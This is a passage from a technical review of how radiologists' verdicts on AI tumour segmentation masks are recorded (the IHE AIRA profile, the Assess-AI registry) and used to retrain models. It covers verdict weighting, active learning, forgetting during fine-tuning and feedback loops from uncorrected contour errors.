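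The record also shows which contours the reviewer left unchanged. They edited three of the original ten slices, added tumour on an eleventh, and opened the other seven without changing anything. A contour they saw and left alone is weaker evidence than one they drew, but stronger than one they never saw. A developer can use this difference when choosing what to train on.

### How AIRA stores a verdict

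A hospital with several models would struggle to combine clinicians' verdicts if every product stored them in its own format. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes profiles, which are specifications for how hospital systems exchange data. Its *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) specifies how to store verdicts on AI output in DICOM, the standard file format and protocol for medical images.

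AIRA defines an "AI Result" as the smallest unit that someone can assess. It can be a whole file, one finding such as a lung nodule, or one observation such as the nodule's longest diameter. Masks usually fit this scheme well because a DICOM segmentation file can hold several numbered segments, one for each tumour, and a reviewer can accept or reject each segment separately. If the model instead saves a screenshot with the contours drawn in, the reviewer can only judge the whole image.

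The verdicts go into a separate file, the assessment status object, which the software stores in the same study as the scan. The file names the reviewer and has an entry for each AI Result. An entry for a mask points to the segmentation file and the segment number, and gives one of six status codes:

| Status code | Meaning | Kept in the new version? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | the reviewer considers the result correct | yes |
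| Modified | the reviewer changed the result to make it correct | yes |
| Added | the reviewer supplied a result that the model missed | yes |
| Rejected | the reviewer considers the result incorrect | no |
| Unable to assess | the reviewer could not tell whether the result was correct | no, by default |
| Unassessed | nobody assessed the result | no, by default |

For the first three codes, the entry also records whether the result is clinically relevant or useful only for quality analysis. Another field shows whether the assessment came from one reviewer, several reviewers, or an automated comparison with one person's recorded findings.

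Suppose the model's file for the liver patient also contains a harmless cyst that the model took for a tumour. The radiologist corrects the metastasis, rejects the cyst and outlines a second metastasis that the model missed. The software then takes three steps:

1. It writes a new version of the segmentation file with the corrected metastasis and the added one, and leaves out the cyst.
2. It writes an assessment status object with three entries. "Modified" and "added" point to the new file, while "rejected" points to the cyst in the old one.
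3. It sends the archive a rejection note for the old file, so that the file no longer appears in ordinary searches. Authorised users can still retrieve it.

A clinician who opens the scan later sees only the masks that the radiologist confirmed, but a developer with access to the hidden file can still compare the two versions. If the radiologist had rejected everything and added nothing, the software would have hidden the old file without writing a new one.

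The rejection note has the title "Rejected for Quality Reasons" whether the reviewer rejected the whole file or corrected one segment. When a reviewer accepts measurements stored as a DICOM structured report, the software replaces the file with a copy marked "verified" and uses the same kind of note to hide the original. Anyone counting rejections should therefore count status codes, not rejection notes.

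### What AIRA leaves out

A rejection in AIRA has no severity grade, so a mask that stops two slices early and a mask drawn on the wrong organ can get the same code. IHE lists this as an open question. It expects grades to interest developers, regulators and hospital quality teams, but to be of little use to the physicians who would have to enter them.

The profile also doesn't define how reviewers should assess a result or how a hospital should make sure the verdicts are right. IHE warns that, without additional processes, the assessments are of limited use for retraining. An accepted mask may still contain errors the reviewer left in place.

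The assessment has no field for much of the liver record, including the reason for a rejection, the time spent and the slices opened. Software can calculate the size of a correction afterwards by comparing the original and reviewed masks, but it can't determine how carefully someone looked at a mask they accepted. The model's version will also be missing if the model never supplied it, because the software copies it from the original file. A department that wants to learn from its verdicts would have to keep this information in its own log, linked to the same file and segment numbers.

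Support for masks is also optional. Software that records assessments under AIRA must handle structured reports, but need not handle segmentation files or the structure sets that radiotherapy uses for contours. A hospital that wants an "AIRA-compliant" viewer to store corrected masks should check before buying that the viewer supports them.

Kämmerer (2025) traces AIRA to a 2024 test event in Trieste, where nine organisations worked on connecting AI to reporting systems and identified the need for such a profile. IHE published the current version for trial implementation in June 2025, so companies can build and test it, but its text may change. On 5 February 2026, the IHE radiology committee kept it at that stage with the comment "Too New", and IHE's list of current profiles, *Radiology (RAD) Domain*, still shows it there. IHE also plans to move the status codes into the DICOM standard before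 it finalises the profile, so early adopters may have to convert their stored verdicts.

### Verdicts entered by the reviewer and verdicts inferred from the report

A department can ask the reviewer for an explicit verdict on each mask, or infer one later by comparing the model's output with the final radiology report. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that comparing the two by hand was the most common way of monitoring AI. Inferring verdicts takes none of the reviewer's time during the reading and covers scans for which nobody recorded a verdict.

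For tumour masks, though, a radiology report seldom contains enough detail. In the earlier example of a sphere with a 20 mm radius, the mask that misses a cap still has a longest diameter of 40 mm. If the radiologist also measures 40 mm, the diameters match despite the missing cap. The match is even weaker evidence that the mask is correct if the radiologist copied the diameter from the model.

If the model marks a cyst and the radiologist's report doesn't mention it, the omission is ambiguous. The radiologist may have thought the model was wrong, or may have agreed that the cyst was there but considered it too trivial to mention. Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) raised the opposite case in *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)*, the proposal that led to AIRA. They asked whether the model's answer is confirmed when neither the model nor the report mentions a collapsed lung, since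 the radiologist might have missed it.

Rising agreement is also hard to interpret. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* compared the findings of two chest X-ray AI products with those of radiologists at two NHS trusts over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, and the study links the rise to growing automation. But the researchers simulated the products' use by running them on past X-rays, so this explanation works only if the radiologists were already seeing AI output when they wrote their reports.

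An explicit verdict can refer to a particular contour and can distinguish "wrong" from "not worth reporting". The verdict still depends on the reviewer noticing the error and bothering to enter it. A missed tumour is especially easy to leave unrecorded because there is no mask to reject, so the reviewer has to draw one or at least mark the location.

If neither the model nor the reviewer marked a tumour, it is absent from both kinds of record. This makes the model look better than it is. Let *s* be the share of tumours that the model finds and *f* the share of its missed tumours that reviewers add. If reviewers keep every tumour that the model found, the records will suggest that it finds

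$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)f}$$

of all tumours. Suppose the model finds 85 of 100. If reviewers add 9 of the other 15, the records contain 94 tumours and the model seems to have found 90% of them. If less careful reviewers add only 5, it seems to have found 94%. The more tumours the reviewers miss, the better the model appears.

To find the remaining tumours, a department needs evidence from outside the review, such as pathology, an independent reader or a later scan. When a tumour is first recorded on a follow-up scan, a radiologist could look back at the earlier scan and record the miss. This would work only for patients who return and tumours that are visible in hindsight.

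### Why recorded rejections undercount errors

At Mayo, radiologists can view and use an algorithm's results without clicking accept, rework or reject, so Cook and colleagues warn that the recorded clicks may understate how often people use an algorithm. Presumably, radiologists also leave some errors they notice unrecorded. A recorded verdict doesn't always show that the reviewer needed the result, either. One new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm also gave verdicts on unneeded body composition results because of how the screen listed them.

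The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to get users to record errors consistently, because doing so added to their workload. In a discussion at the European Congress of Radiology on 5 March 2026, the radiologist Hugh Harvey said busy colleagues were unlikely to search through documentation for an email address to report a single case. He wanted companies to let radiologists report problems from within their normal workflow.

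Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that attendees at the same session also asked whether someone could use a radiologist's disagreement with the AI against them. If a radiologist rejects a mask and the tumour later turns out to be real, the rejection is on file. Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the problem is with the AI, but if only one radiologist does, it may be with that radiologist.

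This is a sensible way to analyse the data, but it may not reassure anyone, because singling out one radiologist is part of what people fear. AIRA records the name of the person who verified each assessment. A department could give developers a code instead of a name and keep the key. It could also agree in advance who may see an individual's verdicts and for what purpose. Reviewers whose colleagues rarely disagree with the model might still prefer to stay silent.

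Harvey estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies, many of them harmless, in "up to 5% to 10%" of their reports. This was an informal remark about radiology AI in general, not based on a study, so it can't serve as an error rate for tumour masks. He contrasted it with published safety data, which make AI look extremely safe because few people publish reports of problems.

Suppose reviewers notice errors they would call discrepancies in 8% of a model's masks but record only a quarter of them. The recorded rate is 2%. If the department then makes recording easier and reviewers record half, the rate doubles to 4% although the model hasn't changed. Harvey's trends and an alarm on the rejection rate are therefore informative only while reviewers keep recording about the same share of errors.

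IHE's proposed use of assessments for monitoring can widen the gap. Reviewers document the incorrect results, and the software can treat everything else as accepted, so an unrecorded error counts as a success. One of the proposed metrics, the "prevalence of correct results", divides the number of accepted results by the total of accepted and modified results. A model with 80 accepted, 10 modified and 30 rejected masks scores 80/90, or 89%, although reviewers accepted only two-thirds of its output. A department is better off keeping separate counts of accepted, modified and rejected masks.

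Peter Mildenberger, a German radiologist, is piloting a simpler approach. When an AI result is really wrong, radiologists reject it from within the PACS, the hospital system that stores and displays images. This should reduce their effort, but it would leave smaller contour errors unrecorded by design. Sergey Morozov, who described the pilot at the congress, stressed that somebody also has to check the rejected cases.

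A department could estimate how many errors go unrecorded by requiring a full verdict on a random sample of masks. If reviewers report discrepancies in 16 of 200 sampled masks (8%) but in only 2% of the rest, then in ordinary work they probably record about a quarter of the errors they notice. The estimate would be rough, because with 200 masks the true rate could plausibly lie between 5% and 13%. It would also leave out errors that reviewers fail to notice.

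### Pooling verdicts in the Assess-AI registry

A single hospital may see too few errors to tell whether the model or its own scanners are causing them. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched the Assess-AI registry in November 2024 to show hospitals how AI performs in their own practice and how they compare with others. Radiology Business reported in *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were contracting or onboarding.

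Assess-AI relies on inferred verdicts, so radiologists don't have to click anything. A hospital submits the AI's result, the text of the final radiology report and scan details. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) requires the model's name and software version with every result, which avoids the gap AIRA allows. Software at the hospital replaces patient and physician identifiers and removes personal details from the report text before anything leaves the site.

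According to the American College of Radiology (2026), a large language model then extracts the radiologist's findings from the report, and the registry compares them with the AI's result. The hospital can review disagreements locally and compare its figures with those of other sites that use AI for the same task. If the same version of a model agrees with radiologists far less often at one hospital than elsewhere, that hospital has reason to check its scanners and settings. A finding that both the AI and the radiologist missed counts as agreement at every site, so pooling more data doesn't reveal it.

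Assess-AI is so far more a precedent than a usable source for tumour masks. The tasks it supported in 2026 include brain haemorrhage, collapsed lung, spinal fracture and breast density, but not tumour outlining. The 2024 specification accepts results such as whether a finding is present, which side it is on and how large it is, but it doesn't accept results as DICOM files, the format in which hospitals store masks. A developer who wants corrected masks from several hospitals would need another way to collect the scans and the original and corrected versions of each mask. IHE notes that hospitals would have to anonymise all of this first, and AIRA doesn't cover the exchange itself.

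## Retraining the model on reviewed masks

Retraining a model on stored verdicts and masks takes four steps:

1. Select the cases to train on, and any that need a new outline first.
2. Decide how much each mask should count, given its verdict and its reviewer.
3. Continue training the existing model on these masks (fine-tuning), or train a new model from the beginning on all the data.
4. Run the new model on further scans, collect the verdicts and repeat.

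*Leveraging AI Predicted and Expert Revised Annotations in Interactive Segmentation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle that ends when experts find nothing substantial left to revise. But a fall in corrections is weak evidence that the model has improved, because reviewers also make few corrections when they leave most of the model's errors in place.

### How much each verdict should count

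If every case counts equally in the loss, the penalty that training reduces, a mask that a hurried reviewer accepted has as much influence as one that a specialist redrew. The developer can instead use a weighted sum over cases:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i a_{v(i)}\,b_{k(i)}\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i a_{v(i)}\,b_{k(i)}}$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and *ℓᵢ* is the average loss over the voxels of case *i*. The weight *a* depends on the verdict *v*, and the weight *b* on the reviewer *k*. In an invented example, a developer has 60 accepted and 30 corrected masks, trusts all the reviewers equally, and sets *a* to 0.2 for accepted masks and 1 for corrected ones. The accepted masks then carry 12 of the 42 units of weight, or 29%, instead of the 67% they would carry with equal weights. *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*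 (Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues, 2025) recommends re-weighting when training mixes experts' labels with a model's own, but suggests no particular weights.

An accepted mask adds little because it repeats what the network already produced. Cross-entropy training adjusts a voxel's raw score in proportion to *y* − *p*, where *y* is the label (1 for tumour, 0 for background) and *p* is the network's output. For a tumour voxel with an output of 0.98, this difference is 0.02 if the reviewer accepts the voxel and −0.98 if the reviewer erases it. An accepted voxel with an output of 0.55 has a larger difference of 0.45, but the reviewer may never have considered that voxel. Training on accepted masks can therefore make a network more certain of its contour without making the contour more accurate.

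Most of the new information in a corrected mask lies where the reviewer moved the edge. In the earlier example, the tumour had a 20 mm radius and the mask fell 1 mm short all the way round, so the reviewer adds about 4,800 voxels and leaves about 28,700 unchanged. Each tumour voxel's push on the network is the gap between the network's output and 1. If the output averaged 0.2 on the added voxels and 0.98 on the others, the added voxels supply a push of 4,800 × 0.8 = 3,840 and the others 28,700 × 0.02 = 574. The added voxels are therefore 14% of the tumour but supply 87% of the push at the start of training, not counting voxels outside the tumour.

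A rejected mask has no *y* until someone redraws the tumour, so the developer can't calculate a loss and has to set *a* to zero. The exception is when the recorded reason for the rejection determines the labels. If the reviewer rejected a mask because the model had outlined a cyst, every voxel in that mask becomes background, and the developer can train on it without a new outline.

Weights can also vary within a mask. If the software logged which slices the reviewer opened, the developer could give a weight of 1 to voxels the reviewer changed, 0.3 to unchanged voxels on slices they opened, and 0 to voxels on slices they never opened. *RootPainter3D* (Smith, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) goes further and calculates the loss only on voxels the user has marked as organ or background, so a mask accepted without any marks contributes nothing to the loss.

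Other developers decide case by case. *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* describes HybridMS, which adds a clinician's mask to the retraining set only if comparing it with the model's mask gives a Dice score below 0.94, a Hausdorff distance above 15 mm or an average surface distance above 20 mm. The third limit is redundant, since the average surface distance can't exceed the Hausdorff distance. The Dice limit makes the same error more likely to qualify on a small tumour. If the model's mask is 1 mm short all round, the Dice score is 0.92 for a tumour of 20 mm radius, so the clinician's mask is added, but 0.95 for a tumour of 30 mm radius, so it isn't.

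One way to set the reviewer's weight *b* is to use independent masks to measure how much each reviewer's contours vary. If one reviewer typically errs by 1 mm and another by 2 mm, standard statistical weighting (one over the squared error) counts the first reviewer's masks four times as much. Luo and colleagues suggest having several people agree on a label to address inconsistency between junior and senior radiologists. Both approaches reduce random error, but neither removes an error that all the reviewers kept from the same starting contour.

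### When rejected cases drop out

Suppose reviewers check the masks for 100 cases, accept 60, correct 30 and reject 10 without redrawing them. The developer can then retrain on 90 masks, which exclude the 10 hardest cases.

The missing cases also distort the test results if the developer takes test cases from the same reviewed masks. Suppose the model's average Dice score is 0.90 on the kind of case that reviewers accept, 0.80 on the kind they correct and 0.30 on the kind they reject. Suppose also that retraining raises the score on the kind they correct to 0.86 and leaves the other two unchanged.

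| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 90 cases with a mask | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Average over all 100 cases | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The developer reports a score of 0.89, while the clinic gets 0.83 and still rejects one mask in ten. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because after ten rounds of 100 cases the developer has 900 masks and still none of the hardest kind.

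Redrawing all ten tumours at 20 minutes each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A faster option is to redraw five, chosen at random, and give each a weight of 2 so that they count for ten cases. The choice has to be random because a clinician would probably pick the five easiest. Scans too blurred for anyone to outline should be left out of training, but the developer should report how many there were.

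### Choosing cases by uncertainty or diversity

In active learning, the developer chooses which cases people outline. Luo and colleagues describe three common versions. Software can rank a whole archive and send the most useful scans to an expert, decide whether to send each new scan as it arrives, or generate artificial images for the expert to label, although these may look unrealistic. In radiotherapy, a clinician checks every mask anyway, so active learning would be more useful for deciding which tumours need an independent outline as well.

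The simplest rule is to choose the cases on which the model is least certain. A common measure for each voxel is the entropy of the network's output:

$$u=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of the model's output is 1 bit at an output of 0.5, about 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. Choosing the cases with the highest entropy fails where the model is confidently wrong. A missed tumour with an output of 0.01 throughout has entropy as low as that of healthy tissue. This method also tends to choose many similar cases, because whatever confuses the model on one scan usually confuses it on others. Developers therefore diversify the selection, for example by adding some randomness to the ranking.

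Luo and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on about 5% to 50% of the labels performed about as well as models trained on all of them. But randomly chosen labels might have worked nearly as well. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) compared five uncertainty-based methods with three kinds of random sampling in more than 7,500 training runs. They used four datasets, including one of kidneys and kidney tumours, with three labelling budgets for each. The software selected small three-dimensional blocks, or patches, for labelling instead of whole scans.

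All five methods beat plain random sampling, which selects many patches of empty background. None reliably beat a stronger baseline, random sampling that centred up to two-thirds of the patches on an organ or tumour, or on its border. Choosing patches by entropy worked best of the five overall, but it selected many patches full of structures to outline, so it probably also required the most work from the annotator.

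On the kidney dataset, active learning did help. The models trained on patches around the kidneys and tumours marked many false positives elsewhere, because they had seen too few kinds of background. The uncertainty-based methods selected those background areas. A developer who trains mostly on the areas around corrected tumours could get similar false positives.

About two months later, the same team presented a method that did beat the improved random sampling. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026), in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, made two changes to selection by entropy. First, the method divides 66% of the budget equally among the classes that the network predicts, using the score

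$$u_c(x)=p_c(x)\,u(x)$$

where *p_c* is the predicted probability of class *c*. With 100 patches and three classes, it chooses 22 patches for each class and the remaining 34 by entropy alone. A small tumour therefore gets its share even if a large organ has more uncertain voxels. Second, the method adds random noise to the scores and reduces it from round to round, to a hundredth of its initial strength by the end. Early rounds therefore sample widely, while later ones concentrate on the most uncertain patches.

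It was the only method that generally outperformed the improved random sampling across 24 settings, and it worked on four more datasets without special tuning. The studies used the datasets' existing complete masks in place of an annotator, so they didn't measure a clinician's time or mistakes. A hospital can't easily check whether active learning saved work on its own data, because it would have to pay for the labelling again with a different method.

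### Choosing cases by conflict with the radiology report

A radiology report contains information that the model's own uncertainty lacks. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merlin Plus*, used reports to choose masks for correction. They wanted to outline tumours in nine organs, including the spleen, bladder and stomach, for which public models were too inaccurate to provide a useful starting contour. They had 25,494 CT scans with reports from Stanford, and their method worked as follows:

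1. A large language model extracted the number, size and location of the tumours from each report.
2. A segmentation model, trained at first on the scans and reports without any tumour masks, gave every voxel a tumour probability.
3. Software changed this output to fit the report. It deleted anything more than 2 cm outside the reported organ, found the most probable position for a ball of the reported diameter, and adjusted the volume inside the ball if it was more than 30% off.
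4. The software calculated the Dice score between the original probabilities and the adjusted mask. A low score meant that it had changed a lot.
5. Radiologists revised the adjusted masks with the lowest scores, with the report in front of them.
6. The developers fine-tuned the model on all the reports and all the masks revised so far, and returned to step 2.

Suppose a report gives a tumour a diameter of 3 cm, which corresponds to a sphere of 14.1 cm³. If the model outlined 12 cm³, the software keeps the volume. If it outlined 8 cm³, the software adds the most probable voxels until the mask reaches 14.1 cm³. If the model missed the tumour, the software still marks one where the probabilities are highest in that organ, but the score is very low and a radiologist sees the case. The hardest cases are therefore used in training, unlike in the example of the ten rejected masks.

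The score can still be high for a bad contour, because a mask with the right diameter and volume but a misplaced edge may need little adjustment. The method also can't find a tumour that the original report left out.

Four radiologists revised about 450 masks in each of three cycles, and the project produced 1,153 tumour masks in five months. To measure the time saved, a radiologist outlined 20 scans both by hand and by revising the model's mask, alternating the order between cases. Scans with only small tumours took 3 minutes with the model and 16 without it, and scans with larger tumours took 18 minutes with it and 52 without. Bassi and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of the two sets of masks, so some of the time saved could come from errors left uncorrected.

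The final model had an average Dice score of 0.33 on test scans from Stanford and 0.34 on scans from elsewhere, compared with at most 0.07 for the public models. The final model's scores are low, but two radiologists who outlined the same tumours had a Dice score of only 0.53 with each other. A model trained on the masks without the reports reached only 0.18 on both sets, so much of the final model's performance came from the reports.

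These scores don't show what correction achieved. Bassi and colleagues don't report scores for each cycle or compare their model with one trained on the same number of hand-drawn masks. The comparison shows that models trained on masks of these tumours do better than models trained without them, which is an effect of more data. The Stanford test masks also weren't independent, because they came from the same process of editing a model's output. Bassi and colleagues don't explain how the masks in the other test set were drawn.

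### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning on the reviewed masks takes less computing time than retraining from scratch because the network starts from what it has already learned, but retraining treats old and new cases alike. In *nnActive*, Lüth and colleagues retrained from scratch in every round because earlier research had found that fine-tuning gave worse models. *CLoPA* (2026) instead fine-tunes nnInteractive, the general-purpose tool described earlier, by periodically adjusting a small subset of the network's parameters as users finish more masks. In tests on eight tasks, the tool rapidly reached expert-level accuracy, including on some tasks where the original model had failed.

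The main danger of fine-tuning is forgetting. If a developer trains only on one hospital's recent cases, the loss does not penalise the network for getting worse on the scans it was trained on before. The network uses the same parameters for both, so changes that improve its performance on the new cases can undo what it learned from the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues showed how severe this can be. They trained a model on 3,410 CT scans from 14 public datasets, then had an expert revise masks of the stomach, aorta, vena cava or gall bladder in 12 further scans. When they fine-tuned the model on the revised organs alone, it lost the organs that the expert hadn't revised:

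| Organ | Dice before | After fine-tuning on revised masks alone | After fine-tuning with the old labels included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Spleen | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Pancreas | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

In the last column, the developers used the same 12 scans but kept the model's own masks for the unrevised organs. Accepted masks can therefore help the network retain what it has learned, even though they add little new information. Fine-tuning on the revised masks alone brought only modest improvements. The aorta's score rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while the scores for the other three revised organs stayed level or fell slightly.

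Adding too much unchanged data may weaken the effect of the corrections. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the 12 revised scans and 188 unrevised ones, the aorta improved by only 2 percentage points, compared with 10 when they used the 12 scans with old labels. But when the original model came from a single dataset, training on all 200 scans worked better for every revised organ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 14 datasets followed different outlining rules, such as whether the stomach includes its cavity, so the additional masks contradicted each other. Their claim that fine-tuning was 16 times faster is based only on the ratio of 200 scans to 12.

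This experiment was about forgetting organs rather than data from earlier hospitals, but training on one dataset after another can also make a model forget how to segment tumours. *Modality-Agnostic Brain Lesion Segmentation with Privacy-aware Continual Learning* (2025) shows a patient from an early brain tumour dataset whose tumour the model outlined well at first but could barely segment by the end of the sequence.

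The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some stored old cases into the new training data. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes it as a successful way to learn from new cases while keeping earlier knowledge. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) measured its effect on a sequence of three gynaecological imaging tasks. Average forgetting on the two earlier tasks was 0.75 with plain fine-tuning, 0.21 with 10% of the old data replayed and 0.08 with 25%. These tasks differed more than the same task would between two hospitals, so a hospital's own update would probably cause less forgetting.

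A method can also score well on forgetting because it barely changes the network. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* found this with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting but left the network worse at the new task. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy on both old and new cases.

Replay can't reconcile two conflicting standards. Suppose clinicians at hospital A draw tumour edges 2 mm further out than those at hospital B, and nothing in the scans shows which hospital they came from. If replayed cases from A carry a quarter of the training weight and the loss is the squared distance, the network learns to draw the edge 0.5 mm outside B's and 1.5 mm inside A's. If the scans do differ between hospitals, the network can learn both standards.

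Replay also depends on the quality of the stored masks. *BBR-Net* (2026) tested replay on heart ultrasound and found that replay failed when the network had first learned from noisy and inconsistent data. A department choosing cases for replay should therefore prefer independent or carefully corrected masks to ones that reviewers merely accepted. It also needs permission to keep the old scans. If it can't store them, *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* suggests pseudo-rehearsal methods, which don't require the original images.

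### How much correction has improved models

In *Human-in-the-loop informed deep learning rectal tumor segmentation on pre-treatment MRI* (2024), Kong, DeSilvio and colleagues trained a model on scans of rectal cancer, had people refine its masks and then retrained it. The median Dice score rose from 0.601 to 0.763 on several groups of patients held back from training, including some from a clinical trial. Annotation also became 20 minutes faster.

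This is a large gain in overlap, but the median Hausdorff distance fell only from 31.8 to 28.4 mm, so in half the patients some part of the contour was still at least 28 mm from the reference. The retrained model probably outlined the main body of the tumour better but still made large errors at the tumour's ends or marked stray patches elsewhere.

Kong and colleagues found a gain of 0.16 by comparing the model before and after the whole procedure. This gain can't be attributed to correction alone, because the published abstract doesn't state whether scans were also added to the training set or whether the test masks were independent.

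Smith and colleagues studied the process in more detail, on an organ instead of a tumour. One physician corrected masks of the heart on 933 CT scans while RootPainter3D kept retraining on all the corrections made so far. The physician also outlined 20 of these hearts by hand in standard planning software, ten at the start and ten at the end. The last ten hearts took an average of 2 minutes and 2 seconds each with the model, compared with 7 minutes and 1 second by hand. The model saved time only after about 110 scans, so a department would have to do a lot of work before it benefited.

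The model's masks scored 0.945 against the hand-drawn ones, and the corrected masks scored 0.952. The corrected masks were much closer to the model's originals, with an overlap of 0.991, so the physician changed very little. The hand-drawn masks weren't fully independent, because the same physician had corrected the last ten hearts in RootPainter3D before outlining them by hand.

More data and better software could each explain some of the improvement. Each correction added a new scan to the training data, and a function that restarted training when progress stalled didn't work for the first 478 hearts. Large tumours next to the heart still caused errors in two of the last 600 scans.

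Researchers could isolate the effect of correction by training three copies of a model on the same new scans, the first with the model's own uncorrected masks, the second with the corrected masks and the third with masks drawn from scratch. Suppose the original model scores 0.60 against independent masks and the three copies score 0.64, 0.74 and 0.77. The additional scans would account for 0.04 of the second copy's gain and correction for 0.10. The third copy's further gain of 0.03 would come from drawing new contours instead of editing the model's. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

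### Learning from "better" or "worse"

Correcting masks takes time, so some developers want to learn from simpler feedback. *Beyond Manual Annotation* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a system in which the expert draws nothing and only judges whether each new mask is better or worse than the previous one. Software produces the masks by clicking on a point in the image, labelling it as lesion or background, and extending that label to areas that look similar. It receives a reward of +1 for "better" and −1 for "worse", and so gradually learns where to click. The resulting masks are then used to train an ordinary segmentation network.

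Zhang tested it on 780 breast ultrasound images, 2,594 photographs of skin lesions and 1,450 images of bowel polyps. Accuracy improved over five rounds on all three sets. The images stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from repeated feedback and training, without human corrections.

No clinician took part. A program compared each new mask with the existing reference mask and returned "better" whenever the Dice score rose, however slightly. A clinician couldn't see a change of 0.001 and might care more about a dangerous error than about total overlap. Zhang also didn't separate training images from test images in any of the datasets, so the test wasn't independent, because the reference masks used to score the system had already guided its learning.

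The method may not save much time either. The software makes five clicks per image in each of five rounds, so an expert would have to give 25 answers per image, or 19,500 for the breast images. At 3 seconds each, that is about 16 hours. Outlining the 780 two-dimensional images at one minute each would take 13 hours and provide exact contours. Comparisons might be more worthwhile for three-dimensional tumours, which take much longer to outline, but the expert would also need longer to compare two masks.

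### Feedback from routine care

Most of the evidence on retraining comes from annotation projects. In Merlin Plus, radiologists produced masks for a dataset. RootPainter3D used scans from patients already selected for another study, and one physician corrected all the heart masks under a single guideline. Projects like these can set aside time for outlining, and their organisers can require someone to redraw every failed mask.

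Feedback from routine care is cheaper to collect, but reviewers record it less completely and less consistently. Luo and colleagues note that current payment systems don't pay radiologists for time spent labelling. They knew of few or no commercial radiology products designed for active learning.

Several hospitals have built parts of the process. *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* describes a PACS in which radiologists can approve or modify a model's glioma masks and store the result. The paper's main accuracy figure, a median Dice score of 0.86 against a neuroradiologist's masks, is for the original model, not a retrained one. Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring*, measured clinicians' edits to a commercial model's organ contours in 103 routine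 head and neck cases to find out what the model needed to do better. These measurements can show a developer which organs need work, but they don't test retraining.

*Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (2020) comes closer to a complete cycle. In its case study, neuroradiologists interpreting MRI scans saw suspected brain metastases flagged by a model and gave feedback through their usual tools. The developers used this feedback to improve the model. According to Luo and colleagues, the aim was to reduce false positives. For that, clinicians need only mark whether each suspected tumour is real, but to improve the model's contours they would have to correct the edges.

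Radiotherapy is a special case because the same patient returns for repeated scans. *Feasibility study of adaptive radiotherapy for esophageal cancer using artificial intelligence autosegmentation* (2023) simulated training a model on a patient's first three treatment sessions and using it to outline the fourth. A person corrected the outline, the researchers retrained the model before the next session, and they repeated this for five predictions in all. If the hospital uses the adapted model for only that patient, it matters much less whether the model forgets what it learned from others. However, an error left in one session's contour could carry over to the next within days.

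There is less evidence on updates to a shared model. *A Preliminary Experience of Implementing Deep-Learning Based Auto-Segmentation* (2021) found that a second phase of training significantly improved organ contours in head and neck cancer. In August 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, still described high-level evidence on repeated updates in clinical workflows as lacking, and aimed to provide some for rectal cancer.

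Until such evidence exists, a department that wants to retrain its model on routine verdicts has good reason to collect them in batches, add independent masks for a random sample and for the rejected cases, and leave the current model unchanged while it does so. Luo and colleagues likewise recommend updating the model periodically, after regulatory approval, rather than changing it while it is in use. Periodic updates give the developer time to look for errors that reviewers left in the masks and to test the new version before it is used for patients.

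## How uncorrected errors return through repeated retraining

Suppose a model draws liver tumours 5 mm too large on the side next to a blood vessel. Reviewers pull the contour only part of the way back, and the department stores the result. When the developer retrains on the stored masks, which are still too large on that side, the next model also includes some of the vessel. Reviewers then start from the new model's contour, creating a feedback loop in which each model's output shapes the data that trains the next.

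Repeated retraining mainly passes on systematic errors. If a model draws some tumours too large and similar ones too small, the labels contradict each other and the errors mostly average out in training. If it makes the same error on every similar tumour, the labels contain no evidence from which the next network could learn that the edge is wrong.

### A simple illustration

Let *eₙ* be the average error of the *n*th model's contour in millimetres, *s* the residual error fraction, and *b* any new bias that each round adds, for example because the network smooths away thin extensions of a tumour. Then

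$$e_{n+1}=s\,e_n+b$$

In the bladder experiment described earlier, physicians left an average of 70% of the starting error, which gives *s* = 0.70. If *b* is zero, an error of 5 mm falls to 3.5 mm after one round of retraining, 2.45 mm after two, and below 1 mm after five. The error therefore fades even if reviewers leave most of it in every mask, as long as nothing adds to it.

If each round adds 0.5 mm, the error stops falling when reviewers remove only as much as the round adds. This happens at

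$$e^*=\frac{b}{1-s}=\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx 1.7\text{ mm}$$

Retraining moves a model's error towards this level, so it can harm a good model under the same conditions in which it helps a bad one. An error that starts at 5 mm falls to 4.0, 3.3 and then 2.8 mm with repeated retraining, while one that starts at 1 mm rises to 1.2 and then 1.3 mm.

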